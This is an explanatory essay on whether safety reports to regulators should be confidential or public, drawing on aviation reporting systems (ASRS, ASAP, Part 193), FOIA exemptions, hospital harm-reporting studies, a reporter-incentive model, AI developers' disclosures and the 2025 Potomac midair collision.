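# Confidential and public reporting of safety risks to regulators

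## What a confidential safety report is and who can read it

A confidential safety report is an account of a danger that a public authority holds and the public cannot obtain. The authority may know who wrote it. Airlines and banks have given American regulators information on these terms for decades, and some AI developers now do the same. Other safety reports are open to anyone who asks. People have long disagreed about which practice makes the public safer, because the people who know most about a hazard usually work for the firm that creates it.

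### Why regulators depend on firms

To write a sensible rule, a regulator has to know how severe and how likely a harm is, what causes it, what firms could do differently, and what effect that would have. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) argues that firms hold most of this information. After a series of blowouts in Firestone tyres, for example, American road-safety officials had to work out how much the heat, underinflation, the tyres and the vehicles each contributed. Manufacturers learn such things in the ordinary course of business, from their own tests and from the complaints of customers and workers.

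Governments can try to rediscover what a firm already knows, but the work is slow. When David Kessler ran the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), he wanted to show that cigarette makers added nicotine to their products. His laboratory staff tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times and found nothing useful. They then spent weeks looking for particles of mica, a possible source of added nicotine. That search also failed, and Kessler found much better evidence inside the industry.

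Ordering firms to disclose information also has limits. An agency needs authority from Congress (the FDA had no general subpoena power in the tobacco case), and its staff must know what to ask for. *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001), a Federal Aviation Administration rule, similarly observes that companies under a reporting mandate tend to report only what it requires.

Coglianese and his co-authors treat an industry's silence as a game. When two firms hold the same damaging fact, each does best if both keep quiet, though either would rather talk if it expected the other to. Both stay silent when their positions are alike, but the silence breaks when their interests differ. For example, a firm that can control a hazard cheaply may gain from a strict rule that costs its rivals more. A regulator's best strategy is therefore to find or create such differences and to protect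 whoever talks from retaliation by the rest of the industry. They conclude that regulators need some secrecy in an otherwise open process. They argue from incentives and do not count the reports that secrecy brought in, and they warn that a regulator who relies on one firm's account will make biased decisions.

The imbalance is just as large in AI. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that much of this information remains undisclosed.

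### Incidents and risk assessments

An incident report describes something that has gone wrong or nearly did. A risk assessment is a firm's advance judgement of what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be.

Outsiders are more likely to know about an incident than about a risk assessment. A crash leaves wreckage and witnesses, and a faulty medical device leaves an injured patient with a doctor and perhaps a lawyer, so a regulator who suspects a firm of hiding incidents can look for this evidence. Nobody can check a risk assessment that way until the harm occurs, because the only sign of it may be a document on the firm's own computers. Near misses fall somewhere in between, since two pilots may be the only people who know how close their planes came to colliding.

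Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, draw a similar contrast for AI models. Once a company sells access to a model, users, outside researchers, journalists and competitors produce evidence about how it behaves. A model used only by the company's own staff produces no such evidence, so regulators rely on what the company chooses or is required to tell them. Under California's SB 53, this includes confidential summaries of risk. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular because a regulator needs information to know what information to demand. Other industries have found ways around this, though these have drawbacks. For example, federal inspectors work on site at American nuclear plants and see monitoring data in real time.

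A reporting scheme that works well for incidents may work badly for risk assessments. An airline that conceals an engine fire runs a real chance of being found out. An engineer's pessimistic estimate is much less likely to come to light, so it is easier to leave out of a filing or never make at all.

### Five arrangements that people call confidential

An anonymous report does not tell the regulator who wrote it. Some critics of the 2001 aviation rule thought anonymous tips made secrecy unnecessary. The FAA replied that officials can seldom question an anonymous source and cannot require that person to fix anything. An airline also cannot anonymously supply streams of flight-recorder data for its experts and the government's to analyse together.

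The regulator may know who wrote a confidential report, but the public cannot get the document. More than one official may read the report. In a 1993 case about people who talk to the FBI, the Supreme Court held that a statement can be confidential even if the speaker expects it to be shared with a limited group. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* now includes this point for federal agencies.

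De-identifying a report removes the names and details that would reveal its source. Under the aviation rule, these include the names of people and companies, street addresses, phone numbers and e-mail addresses. A report can be confidential first and de-identified later. NASA, for example, runs a scheme that receives reports in confidence from pilots and others, de-identifies them and shares the results with the aviation community. Airlines feared that readers would misuse even de-identified data, and the FAA declined to promise that it would release such data in every programme.

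Legal privilege keeps a document out of legal proceedings but does not by itself stop people from publishing it. A 2005 U.S. statute on patient safety provides both protections for analyses of errors that hospitals send to specialist bodies called patient safety organisations. One clause protects the analyses from subpoenas, pre-trial discovery, public records requests and use as evidence. Another forbids disclosure, with a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each knowing or reckless breach. Each protection has its own exceptions. For instance, a judge may release an analysis to a criminal court after reading it privately and finding evidence of a crime that is material to the case and not reasonably available elsewhere. The statute does not protect the original facts of an error, including the patient's medical record, even if the hospital sends a copy of the record to the safety organisation.

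A redacted report is published with some passages removed. What the public can read depends on who chooses those passages and by what rule. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has proposed letting developers black out material that is sensitive for security, legal or commercial reasons, or that belongs to third parties, but not findings that merely make them look bad. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on outside evaluators who work within AI companies, proposes similar limits.

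Immunity, a promise that a report will not lead to punishment, is separate from all of these. A regulator can keep a report secret and still fine its author, or publish it without imposing a penalty. The aviation rule of 2001 deals only with disclosure and leaves enforcement policy to each programme. NASA (2021) lists the separate conditions that pilots must meet for relief from a penalty, including filing a written report within ten days.

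### Public records laws and their exemptions

A public records law lets anyone request documents held by government, subject to listed exemptions. The US federal law, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), covers documents that an agency obtained from a company as well as those its own staff wrote. Its nine exemptions allow an agency to withhold information but do not require it to, according to *Application and Modification of Exemption 8* (1995), a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises on how agencies work. Congress sometimes forbids release, as it did for voluntary aviation reports in 1996, after airlines had refused to let FAA staff take flight data off company premises for fear that a government copy would become a public record.

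Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and commercial or financial information that is privileged or confidential. Courts define a trade secret narrowly. Under the leading test, as the Department of Justice's guide to the Act summarises it, the secret must relate directly to how a company makes its product. A federal appeals court held that an airbag's features and performance were not trade secrets because they concern how the airbag behaves rather than how it is made.

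The broader half of the exemption does more to keep safety reports private. Courts read "commercial" broadly, and one treated the nuclear industry's health and safety reports as commercial because their release could hurt the utilities' business. Courts have also come to interpret "confidential" more favourably to firms. From 1974 an agency generally had to show that release would make information harder to obtain in future or would cause the firm substantial competitive harm. In 1992 an appeals court relaxed this test for voluntary submissions, which stayed private if the firm did not customarily publish such material. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in a case about individual shops' food-stamp revenue. Information now counts as confidential at least where its owner keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide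 whether that assurance is required.

A company's habit of keeping information secret is therefore a large part of the case for continuing to keep it secret. But under the Department of Justice's interpretation, an agency can defeat a claim that a filing was confidential by telling companies beforehand that it will publish the filing.

FOIA's Exemption 8 covers anything "contained in or related to" reports on a bank's examination, operation or condition, and courts have read it broadly. According to the Department of Justice, judges have found that it serves to prevent runs on banks when an examiner's frank criticism gets out and to keep bankers cooperating with examiners. The protection can continue after the bank has closed. FOIA generally requires an agency to release any non-exempt portions it can reasonably separate, but an appeals court has allowed agencies to withhold an entire bank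 examination report. In 1991 Congress made an exception for the report an inspector general must write when a bank failure causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund. The public can get that report on request, with only customers' identities removed.

### From finding to remedy

A report makes nobody safer by sitting in a file. For it to reduce danger, five things have to happen:

1. The firm finds a problem.
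2. Someone writes it down candidly.
3. The regulator understands it.
4. Someone with the power to act does so.
5. Outsiders can check the result.

The best argument for confidentiality is that an engineer will write less candidly if she expects a hostile lawyer or a reporter to read her memo. Fear of publicity may even discourage a firm from looking for problems, since finding them can bring pressure to make expensive changes. But a firm may also see little reason to look if it expects nobody outside to notice.

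Secrecy may help a regulator understand a report if it makes the firm willing to hand over raw data and answer follow-up questions. But it also prevents independent specialists from pointing out what the regulator's staff missed. Its effect on whether anyone acts on the report is harder to judge. An agency with strong powers can order a repair without telling the public. But customers, insurers and legislators also have power over firms, and they cannot use it on a problem they don't know about.

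Confidentiality is most clearly harmful when outsiders want to check how well a company manages its risks. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, found that most of them publicly acknowledge none. It points out that outsiders therefore cannot tell a company that manages its risks well without disclosing them from one that does not manage them at all. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that companies have stronger reasons to follow good practice when their assessments are both public and verified, because outsiders could see departures from it. Verification matters as much as publication here, since an unverified public report may be no more truthful than a private one.

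Commenters on the aviation rule argued that the public must also be able to see how the government handles safety problems. The FAA agreed, but answered that the public lost nothing, because the agency would never receive some of the information without a promise of secrecy. This argument is persuasive only for reports that would not have come in otherwise, and the FAA conceded that it already received quite a bit of voluntary information without protection.

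### One finding in three systems

A hypothetical company makes a valve for hospital ventilators and expects one in 100,000 to fail each year. After new tests, it estimates one in 10,000. With 40,000 valves in use, that means about four failures a year instead of one every two and a half years. A single hospital is unlikely to see enough failures to notice a pattern. The company's engineers suspect a seal that hardens in heat.

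In a fully private system, the company sends the regulator everything, including the engineers' doubts about the seal and the price of replacing it. Officials ask for the test data and press for a new design. A journalist who requests the file gets nothing, because the company keeps such tests private and the agency has promised to do the same. Patients are safer if the officials act promptly, though they never hear about the problem. If nobody reads the file for a year, hospitals keep using the valve and don't complain, because they don't know anything is wrong. Another manufacturer that buys the same seal learns of the problem only if the regulator warns it.

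A partly public system might give the regulator the same file and publish a page with the model number, the new failure rate and the date of the repair, but not the recipe for the seal. Hospitals could act on that page. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends a similar division for AI companies, with high-level summaries for the public and sensitive detail for regulators and trusted third parties. The value of a summary would depend on who writes it, though, because someone could truthfully write only that "the company has revised its reliability estimate" or, even less informatively, that a review took place.

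In a fully public system, anyone can read the whole file as soon as the company submits it. Hospitals check their ventilators, the other manufacturer tests its seals, and a university engineer may spot a mistake in the calculation. Some hospitals may also withdraw ventilators even though patients would be safer with them than without them. The larger worry is that the company's next file will reveal less. Its lawyers now read every draft, and the engineers' suspicion about the seal may appear only as a remark about normal variation. The company may not commission the next round of tests at all, or it may buy better seals because it has already lost orders once.

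Definitions cannot settle whether secrecy brings authorities candid findings that they would otherwise never see, or only hides findings that they could have obtained anyway. What changes conduct is a separate question, because a regulator can know that a ventilator has a defective valve and still allow it to be used.

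## How protection from punishment changes what is reported

TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on 1 December 1974 while approaching Dulles Airport, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *ASRS*, the United pilots reported the incident to a new programme inside their company, and United warned its other pilots, but nobody had a way to warn pilots at TWA.

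The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs and the FAA largely pays for. It has taken reports since April 1976, and its history shows what people will admit to under different kinds of protection.

### Why the reports go to NASA

The FAA began with its own programme in the spring of 1975. It offered to waive disciplinary action against anyone who promptly reported an incident, and against the others involved, unless the case involved a crime, an accident or something like gross negligence. Most aviation organisations opposed the programme. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces their distrust to the FAA's earlier work on near misses. The agency had run a reporting scheme from 1968 to 1971 but withdrew its promise of immunity after about a year. Reports then fell so far that the FAA gave up on the scheme. Many pilots also believed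 the agency had manipulated or left out data they had helped it collect.

So the FAA asked NASA, a research agency with no power to fine pilots or suspend their licences, to take over. Pilots' and controllers' organisations agreed to recommend the new system to their members after winning some changes, including the removal of airline names and aircraft models from the database. Reports rose about tenfold. Billings, one of the system's founders, counted 1,464 in the first quarter.

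The FAA had already offered a waiver in 1975, so the waiver alone cannot explain the jump. The reports now went to a different recipient, and the organisations now vouched for the system. The effects of these two changes cannot be separated using the figures.

### What NASA does with a report

The reporting form for NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, with the reporter's name still attached. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid, NASA alerts whoever can fix it without revealing the source.

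An analyst who needs more detail may phone the pilot. NASA then date-stamps the identification strip and returns it without keeping a copy. It also deletes anything in the report's text that could identify a person or company, and destroys the original. After that, NASA could not name the pilot even if the FAA asked. The returned strip is the pilot's proof of filing, needed only if the FAA learns of the incident some other way. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

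This protection limits follow-up, because nobody can question the reporter after NASA returns the identification strip. In 1979, analysts wanted to call back about 16% of reporters and reached about 70% of those. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that NASA does not verify the reports. NASA also has no power to order a repair.

### The fight over immunity

In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, William Reynard, then director of ASRS, distinguishes two promises that people often confuse. "Use immunity" means the FAA will not use a report, or anything it learns from one, to punish someone. "Transactional immunity" means the FAA will waive the penalty for a reported violation even when it learns of the violation from somebody else. Use immunity has caused little trouble, but transactional immunity caused a political fight within three years.

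Under the original waiver, if anyone involved in an incident reported it within five days, the FAA dropped its case against everyone involved, with the exceptions mentioned above. In March 1979 Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA, proposed to abolish the waiver and keep only the secrecy. He said that immunity had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency completed 324. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule. Bond also claimed that the reports contained little the FAA did not already know.

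Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, disputed Bond's claim of damage. About 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether a report existed, and he blamed faulty FAA equipment or procedures for another 40%. There was also evidence against Bond's other claim. Two pilots had separately told ASRS that controllers near Las Vegas sent them down to 3,500 feet in an area where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. The FAA changed its procedures there after NASA passed on the warning.

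The two sides compromised, and the terms have changed little since. The FAA now waives a fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

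The waiver covers only the person who files, so a co-pilot has to file a separate report to get it. The FAA can still record a violation, which counts against the pilot for the next five years. AIN's *NASA Clarifies Its Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2007) points out that pilots can keep filing as many reports as they like in that time, but without the waiver.

Reports to ASRS increased after the waiver was narrowed. The system received about 5,500 a year before the change. By the time Reynard wrote, it had received more than 297,000 in a little over nineteen years, an average of roughly 15,000 a year. More flying and wider awareness of the system may account for much of that growth. The figures also do not show what would have happened if Bond had abolished the waiver altogether.

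Annual intake was 107,879 reports in 2019, fell to 65,656 in 2020 as the pandemic grounded flights, and rose to 106,087 in 2023. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) gives an average of about 11,000 a month for the first part of 2025. In February 2026 the total was 8,846, more than half from airline and air-taxi pilots. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives a total of over 2.3 million since 1976.

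### Letting the regulator into the room

Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report to a programme at their own airline. A committee with one member each from the airline, the union and the FAA reviews every report. If all three accept it, the FAA generally takes no action against the employee, and the committee usually works out how to prevent a repeat. If they reject it, the FAA can take enforcement action, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

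The FAA therefore learns about a problem while somebody can still investigate it, which is rarely possible with ASRS. But employees have to trust a committee that includes both their employer and their regulator. NASA, which runs the rival ASRS, sees other weaknesses. Worries about liability may distort an airline's investigation, and the airline may suppress findings that make it look bad. Lessons may also stay inside the company, as they did at United in 1974. Most ASAP programmes now reduce that risk by sharing their reports with ASRS.

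A 2001 FAA rule, rather than the ASAP committee or the NASA strip, determines what the public can read. The rule, Part 193 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, lets the FAA withhold a programme's voluntarily submitted information from public records requests if disclosure would discourage people from supplying it and the information helps the agency do its job. The FAA has done this for ASAP, but it can still release information in some circumstances, for instance to explain why a rule has to change or to correct an unsafe condition.

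A pilot who fears losing her licence cares mostly about what the committee decides. Her airline may care more about Part 193, because a newspaper story would hurt it more than a small fine.

### Denmark makes reporting compulsory

Denmark combined protection with a duty to report. Until 2001, journalists could obtain Danish pilots' incident reports on request, and filing one did not protect a pilot from prosecution, according to a conference paper for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. Parliament then passed a law for a compulsory, confidential and non-punitive reporting system covering air traffic controllers and pilots. The law gives employees immunity and makes it an offence to reveal what they reported, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, which draws on an article by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at Naviair, the Danish air traffic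 control company.

Danish controllers reported many more incidents after the law took effect. The law created a duty to report, removed the threat of punishment, closed the files to the press and made leaking a crime. The duty to report could have raised the numbers by itself, and so could the publicity around the new system. People who favour immunity often cite the increase as proof that it works, but comparing one year with the next cannot show how much each change contributed.

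It also cannot show whether flying became safer. More reports could mean that controllers made more mistakes, or that they admitted to more of them. One way to tell is to compare the reports with a record that does not depend on anyone's honesty, such as radar data on aircraft that came too close together. If the radar count stayed level while reports rose, that would mean controllers were admitting to more of their mistakes. A comparison with a similar country that had kept its old law would also help.

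### The reporter's choice

A simple formula can explain much of this behaviour. Suppose a pilot has broken an altitude limit by mistake. She should file a report if

b + q·s > c + e·s

Here b is what she gains if somebody fixes the underlying problem, c is the effort of filing, and s is the sanction. The chance that the FAA finds out without her report is q, and the chance that her report leads to the sanction is e. If she says nothing, she can expect to lose q·s. If she files, the waiver removes that loss, but she spends effort c and can expect to lose e·s.

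Let b = 1, c = 0.5, s = 100 and q = 0.02. The left side is then 1 + 2 = 3. If she believes that her report has a 20% chance of getting her punished (e = 0.2), the right side is 0.5 + 20 = 20.5, and she keeps quiet. If a trusted intermediary cuts that chance to 1%, the right side falls to 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and she files. The two sides are equal at e = 0.025, so she files if she believes the chance is below 2.5%.

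The term q·s belongs on the left only if there is a waiver. Without one, the FAA can punish her for a violation it discovers independently, whether or not she has filed, so that risk gives her no reason to file. The table shows what happens when secrecy and the waiver vary separately.

| Chance that the report brings the sanction (e) | Waiver? | Benefit of filing | Cost of filing | Does she file? |
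|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Yes | 3 | 20.5 | No |
| 0.01 | Yes | 3 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 0.01 | No | 1 | 1.5 | No |
| 0 | No | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

With these numbers, a reporting system can work without a waiver if secrecy is perfect, but a waiver is not enough if secrecy fails. This fits Reynard's view that a reporting system might succeed without transactional immunity but needs use immunity. It also shows why the pilots' groups fought Bond's plan to keep the secrecy but end the waiver. The waiver made up two-thirds of the benefit of filing in this example, and without it, a pilot who doubted the secrecy even slightly would have stopped reporting.

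The value of 0.02 for q is only an assumption, but a plausible one. Eisenbraun cites an analysis from the late 1970s in which about 3% of ASRS reports dealt with FAA enforcement matters. Those reports must have included some by pilots who knew that somebody had seen them. *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), acknowledges that pilots often file to obtain the waiver. Under the formula, a pilot whose mistake was witnessed has a stronger reason to report than one whose mistake nobody noticed. The waiver therefore gives pilots the least reason to report the incidents that the FAA is least likely to learn about in any other way.

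A heavier penalty makes the pilot more likely to report if she thinks silence is riskier than filing (q is larger than e). It makes her less likely to report if she distrusts the system and thinks filing is riskier (e is larger than q).

### When a company has to file

A company that is legally required to file a safety report can still decide how much to disclose. For each doubtful finding, it faces the same choice as the pilot. The hypothetical maker of ventilator valves, for example, has to decide whether to mention its engineers' suspicion about the seal.

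Suppose b, c, s and e have the same values as in the case where the pilot filed, so that the company loses 1.5 by mentioning the seal. But no one outside the company has heard about the suspicion, and q, the chance that the regulator discovers it independently, may be only one in a thousand. The benefit of candour is then 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, and the company leaves the seal out. It would include the seal if q rose above one in 200. Inspectors who read test records, or employees who can safely talk to the regulator, might raise q that far, but a promise of secrecy does not change it.

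Unlike the pilot, the company may also have to pay to fix what it reports. A pilot who reports a confusing taxiway sign does not have to buy a new one, but the valve maker may have to redesign its valve if it admits to a bad seal. Suppose a redesign would cost 50 and the regulator has a one-in-ten chance of ordering it. That adds 5 to the expected cost of reporting, for a total of 6.5, and the company will now report only if the chance of discovery exceeds 5.5%. Keeping the report confidential cannot remove this cost either, because the regulator wants the report to lead to a redesign.

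A pilot reports to NASA rather than directly to the FAA, whereas a company usually files with the same agency that can punish it. Confidentiality protects the company from customers and competitors but not from that agency. The regulator could offer immunity for whatever the company volunteers, but it would then lose the power to punish some serious failures. It could instead punish concealment more heavily than the fault itself, which works only if someone has a real chance of detecting the concealment. The formula cannot represent this option because it uses a single s for both penalties.

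Reynard thought that compulsory systems produce more reports but shallower ones, because people fill in the boxes and wonder how the authorities will use their answers. He ran a voluntary system, so he had a stake in the comparison. But his complaint is consistent with the fact that candor remains largely voluntary even when the law requires a company to submit a report.

### What hospitals fail to notice

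The cases so far involve people who knew they had something to report, but in hospitals much can go unreported because no one recognizes it as reportable.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which shields hospitals' analyses of errors, also bars hospitals from punishing employees who report errors in good faith for those analyses. If fear of punishment were the main obstacle to reporting, one would expect hospitals' own systems to record most of the harm their patients suffer with this protection in place.

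The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services has twice checked how much patient harm hospitals' incident reporting systems capture. Investigators identified cases of harm among patients covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, and then looked for those cases in the systems. The earlier study, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, published in January 2012, estimated that the systems had captured only 14% of the harm. It used a random sample of 780 patients, according to *US hospital incident reporting systems do not capture most adverse events* (Roehr, 2012).

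According to *Most hospital errors unreported, HHS says*, hospital administrators said that staff did not see 61% of all events as reportable. Another 25% were events of a kind that staff commonly report but had not reported in these cases. Together these made up the 86% of events that went unreported. Fear may explain some of the 25%, along with haste and forgetfulness. Even if fear explained all of it, removing it would have raised the share of events reported only from 14% to 39%. But that limit depends on the administrators' account, and a nurse who is afraid to report an event may find it easier to say that she did not think it was reportable.

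The second study, published in July 2025, found 299 harm events among 770 patients who had left hospital in October 2018. The hospitals had missed 49% of these events, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports. Some of the rise from 14% to 51% captured may come from a wider definition of what counts as captured. The 2012 figure covered only incident reporting systems, while HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* counted events that appeared in incident reports "or other surveillance systems".

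The reasons for missing events had changed less than the totals. Staff did not regard 46% of the missed events as harm, according to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. In other cases, they said recording such events was not standard practice. The inspector general blamed narrow definitions of harm and recommended that federal agencies agree on common ones. A promise of immunity would do little to get nurses to report injuries they regard as ordinary complications of treatment.

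Hospitals investigated few of the patient harm events they captured and made improvements after even fewer. They also reported few captured events to state authorities or to CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, according to a companion memorandum, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

Neither study tested the 2005 act, since neither compared hospitals with and without its protection. The act may have led hospitals to be more candid in the analyses they did write. But thirteen years after Congress passed it, hospitals still failed to capture about half of the harm.

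### Why more reports do not mean more harm

The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen, how many of them people notice, and how many of those people choose to report. Suppose an airline has 1,000 incidents in a year and its staff report 10% of them, or 100. The next year it has 800 incidents, but its staff trust the system more and report 30%, or 240. Anyone who ranked airlines by their number of reports would penalize this one for reporting more honestly. The same problem affects hospital report cards that rely on hospitals' own reports.

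Real figures are just as hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs an ASAP for charter operators, received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. It suggested that winter weather and holiday traffic had raised the early figures, that its members might be flying more safely, and that fewer people might be taking part. The numbers fit all three explanations. Its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* called the year's lower volume of reports encouraging but said the foundation would watch for "Reporting Fatigue".

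Several people may also report the same incident. The foundation's 2,079 reports for 2025 described 1,458 events. ASRS combines duplicates into one record in its database, but its monthly intake includes every report. That intake also rises when an airline starts sending its ASAP reports to NASA electronically, even if its pilots fly and file reports exactly as before. However, fewer than 20% of reports enter the database, according to FAA's *Business Rules* for the data, and analysts decide which ones get a full entry.

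A count of reports can provide a minimum. doc.surf's *Aviation Safety Reporting System* quotes the ASRS staff as saying that pilots and controllers reported 34,404 altitude overshoots, in which a plane climbs or descends past its assigned height, between 1988 and 1994. The staff concluded that at least that many had happened, and probably far more. Such a minimum may be enough to show a regulator that a problem exists, though the regulator would still have to act on it. Whether it had done so became a bitter question after the collision over Washington in January 2025. To learn whether the problem is growing, a regulator needs a measurement that does not depend on who chose to report. The hospital inspectors had one because they looked for injured patients before they looked for reports.

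## What aviation regulators did with reports the public could not read

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. Investigators soon learned that airliners and helicopters had passed close to each other near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024.

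The count comes from *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents. The count includes every time an airliner and a helicopter were less than a nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. Most of these encounters were probably not near misses. Pilots around Washington often kept clear of other aircraft by eye (visual separation), and radar cannot show whether a pilot was doing so. In 85 of the encounters, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

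Nobody had routinely added up the radar data behind the figure, so it had not been hidden. The public learned of it in March 2025. That month the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a press conference that traffic at the airport posed an "intolerable risk to aviation safety", according to Flying's *NTSB Urges ‘Immediate Action’ at D.C. Airport Following Fatal Midair*.

### How airlines and the FAA pool their data

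The count came from Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a programme through which the FAA and the aviation industry combine their safety data. Airlines contribute the reports their employees file under ASAP, along with recordings from their planes' computers. The FAA adds radar tracks and reports from air traffic controllers. A contractor, the MITRE Corporation, removes identifying details from the companies' data, analyses the combined data and gives members online dashboards, where an airline can compare its record with the rest of the industry's. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, said its data took three to six months to appear.

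ASIAS grew from 42 members in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines. The Army did not take part.

Outsiders can read some of the databases that ASIAS draws on, but not the data that companies contribute. Under a 2012 agreement, even the NTSB's accident investigators may ask only about specific airline accidents, and the programme's executive board must approve each request and anything the investigators publish from it. After the Washington collision, the investigators received only de-identified summaries of the voluntary reports that pilots and controllers had filed through their employers.

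Before the crash, ASIAS had identified some danger along the river, but farther from the runways. Its evidence came from equipment that orders an airliner's pilots to climb or descend when a collision looks imminent. To avoid false alarms, the equipment does not give these orders below 900 feet during a descent, so ASIAS could not use them to detect close calls just before landing. A less urgent alert still works at lower heights, but about half of the airliners using the airport were not set up to record it.

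Planes near the airport received 13.9 of the urgent orders per 10,000 flights, below the national average of 21.7. A public FAA ranking of airports by this measure would have reassured people about the airspace where the aircraft collided.

### Secret data and neglected data

The NTSB compared what each set of records contained and who could read it before the crash.

| Records | Contents for the area near the airport | Who could read them |
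|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to their airlines (ASAP) | 85 close calls with helicopters, 2020–2024 | Airlines and ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26 close calls, 2011–2023 | FAA and ASIAS |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | 90 close calls, 2013–2024 | FAA and ASIAS |
| FAA near-collision database | 30 events of all kinds, 1987–2021 | The public, but with no new entries after 2021 |
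| NASA's ASRS | 33 close calls, 1988–2024 | The public |
| FAA tool that scans radar for risky encounters | The 15,214 encounters, 2021–2024 | FAA and ASIAS, but not widely available |
| FAA archive of flight paths | 348 encounters within 500 feet, 2018–2025 | FAA |
| Army safety reports | None | The Army |

The promise of secrecy that kept outsiders from reading pilots' and controllers' voluntary reports does not explain why the FAA made so little use of its own radar data. The agency used its archive of flight paths mainly to measure how efficiently traffic moved. After the crash, analysts used the same archive to check 523 helicopter flights along the stretch of river where the collision happened, and found that 260 had gone above their height limit at least once.

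The FAA had built the scanning tool to find risky encounters. Between June 2022 and May 2025, the tool flagged 874 encounters around the airport for staff to review, and the staff classified none of them as a near midair collision. They focused on whether anyone had broken a rule and did not normally look for voluntary reports. The FAA introduced a deeper review in 2022 but withdrew it for revision after three months.

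Some of the evidence was already public in NASA's ASRS database. In April 2024, an airline pilot reported that a helicopter had passed about 300 feet below his plane as he came in to land, and that controllers had not warned him. He asked for better separation between planes and helicopters on that approach. A search of both public databases would have found at most 63 events in more than 30 years, while radar recorded about 390 encounters a month by a much looser definition.

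Those definitions also caused problems inside the government. Price (2026) told the board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that early and later counts had conflicted and that the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter. Homendy made a similar complaint to senators about fragmented data, according to AAAE's *Hearing Report*.

### What the FAA did about the helicopter route

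The airport's controllers had known about the danger for years. In 2013 a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet near the site of the later collision. Controllers formed a working group and proposed moving or closing part of Route 4, a helicopter route along the river's east bank. A helicopter flying over the shoreline at 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below a plane approaching runway 33, where the American Airlines jet was about to land when the collision happened.

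Higher managers did not adopt the proposal, and members of the group remembered getting little explanation. The controllers also asked the FAA to mark the riskiest places as "hotspots" on helicopter charts. The agency refused, saying that hotspots concern movement on the ground. Its rules required a review of the charts every year, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the Washington charts.

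AIN's *FAA Progresses on NTSB Recs in Midair Investigation, but Much To Do* (2026) reports that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that "the issue was not a lack of data" but a failure to act on it. This was true of the FAA, but other organisations did lack data. PSA Airlines could not see the radar counts, and neither it nor the pilots' union had identified a heightened risk of collision with helicopters. The Army had not asked the FAA for data, and its own pilots had filed no reports of near misses in the area. One helicopter operator did change its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been setting off collision warnings in airliners. The NTSB therefore blamed both limited access to the data and limited use of it.

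Despite protections for people who reported problems, some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety issues, and one specialist refused to speak to investigators until she had retired. Other staff, the controllers at the airport, said they were comfortable filing voluntary reports.

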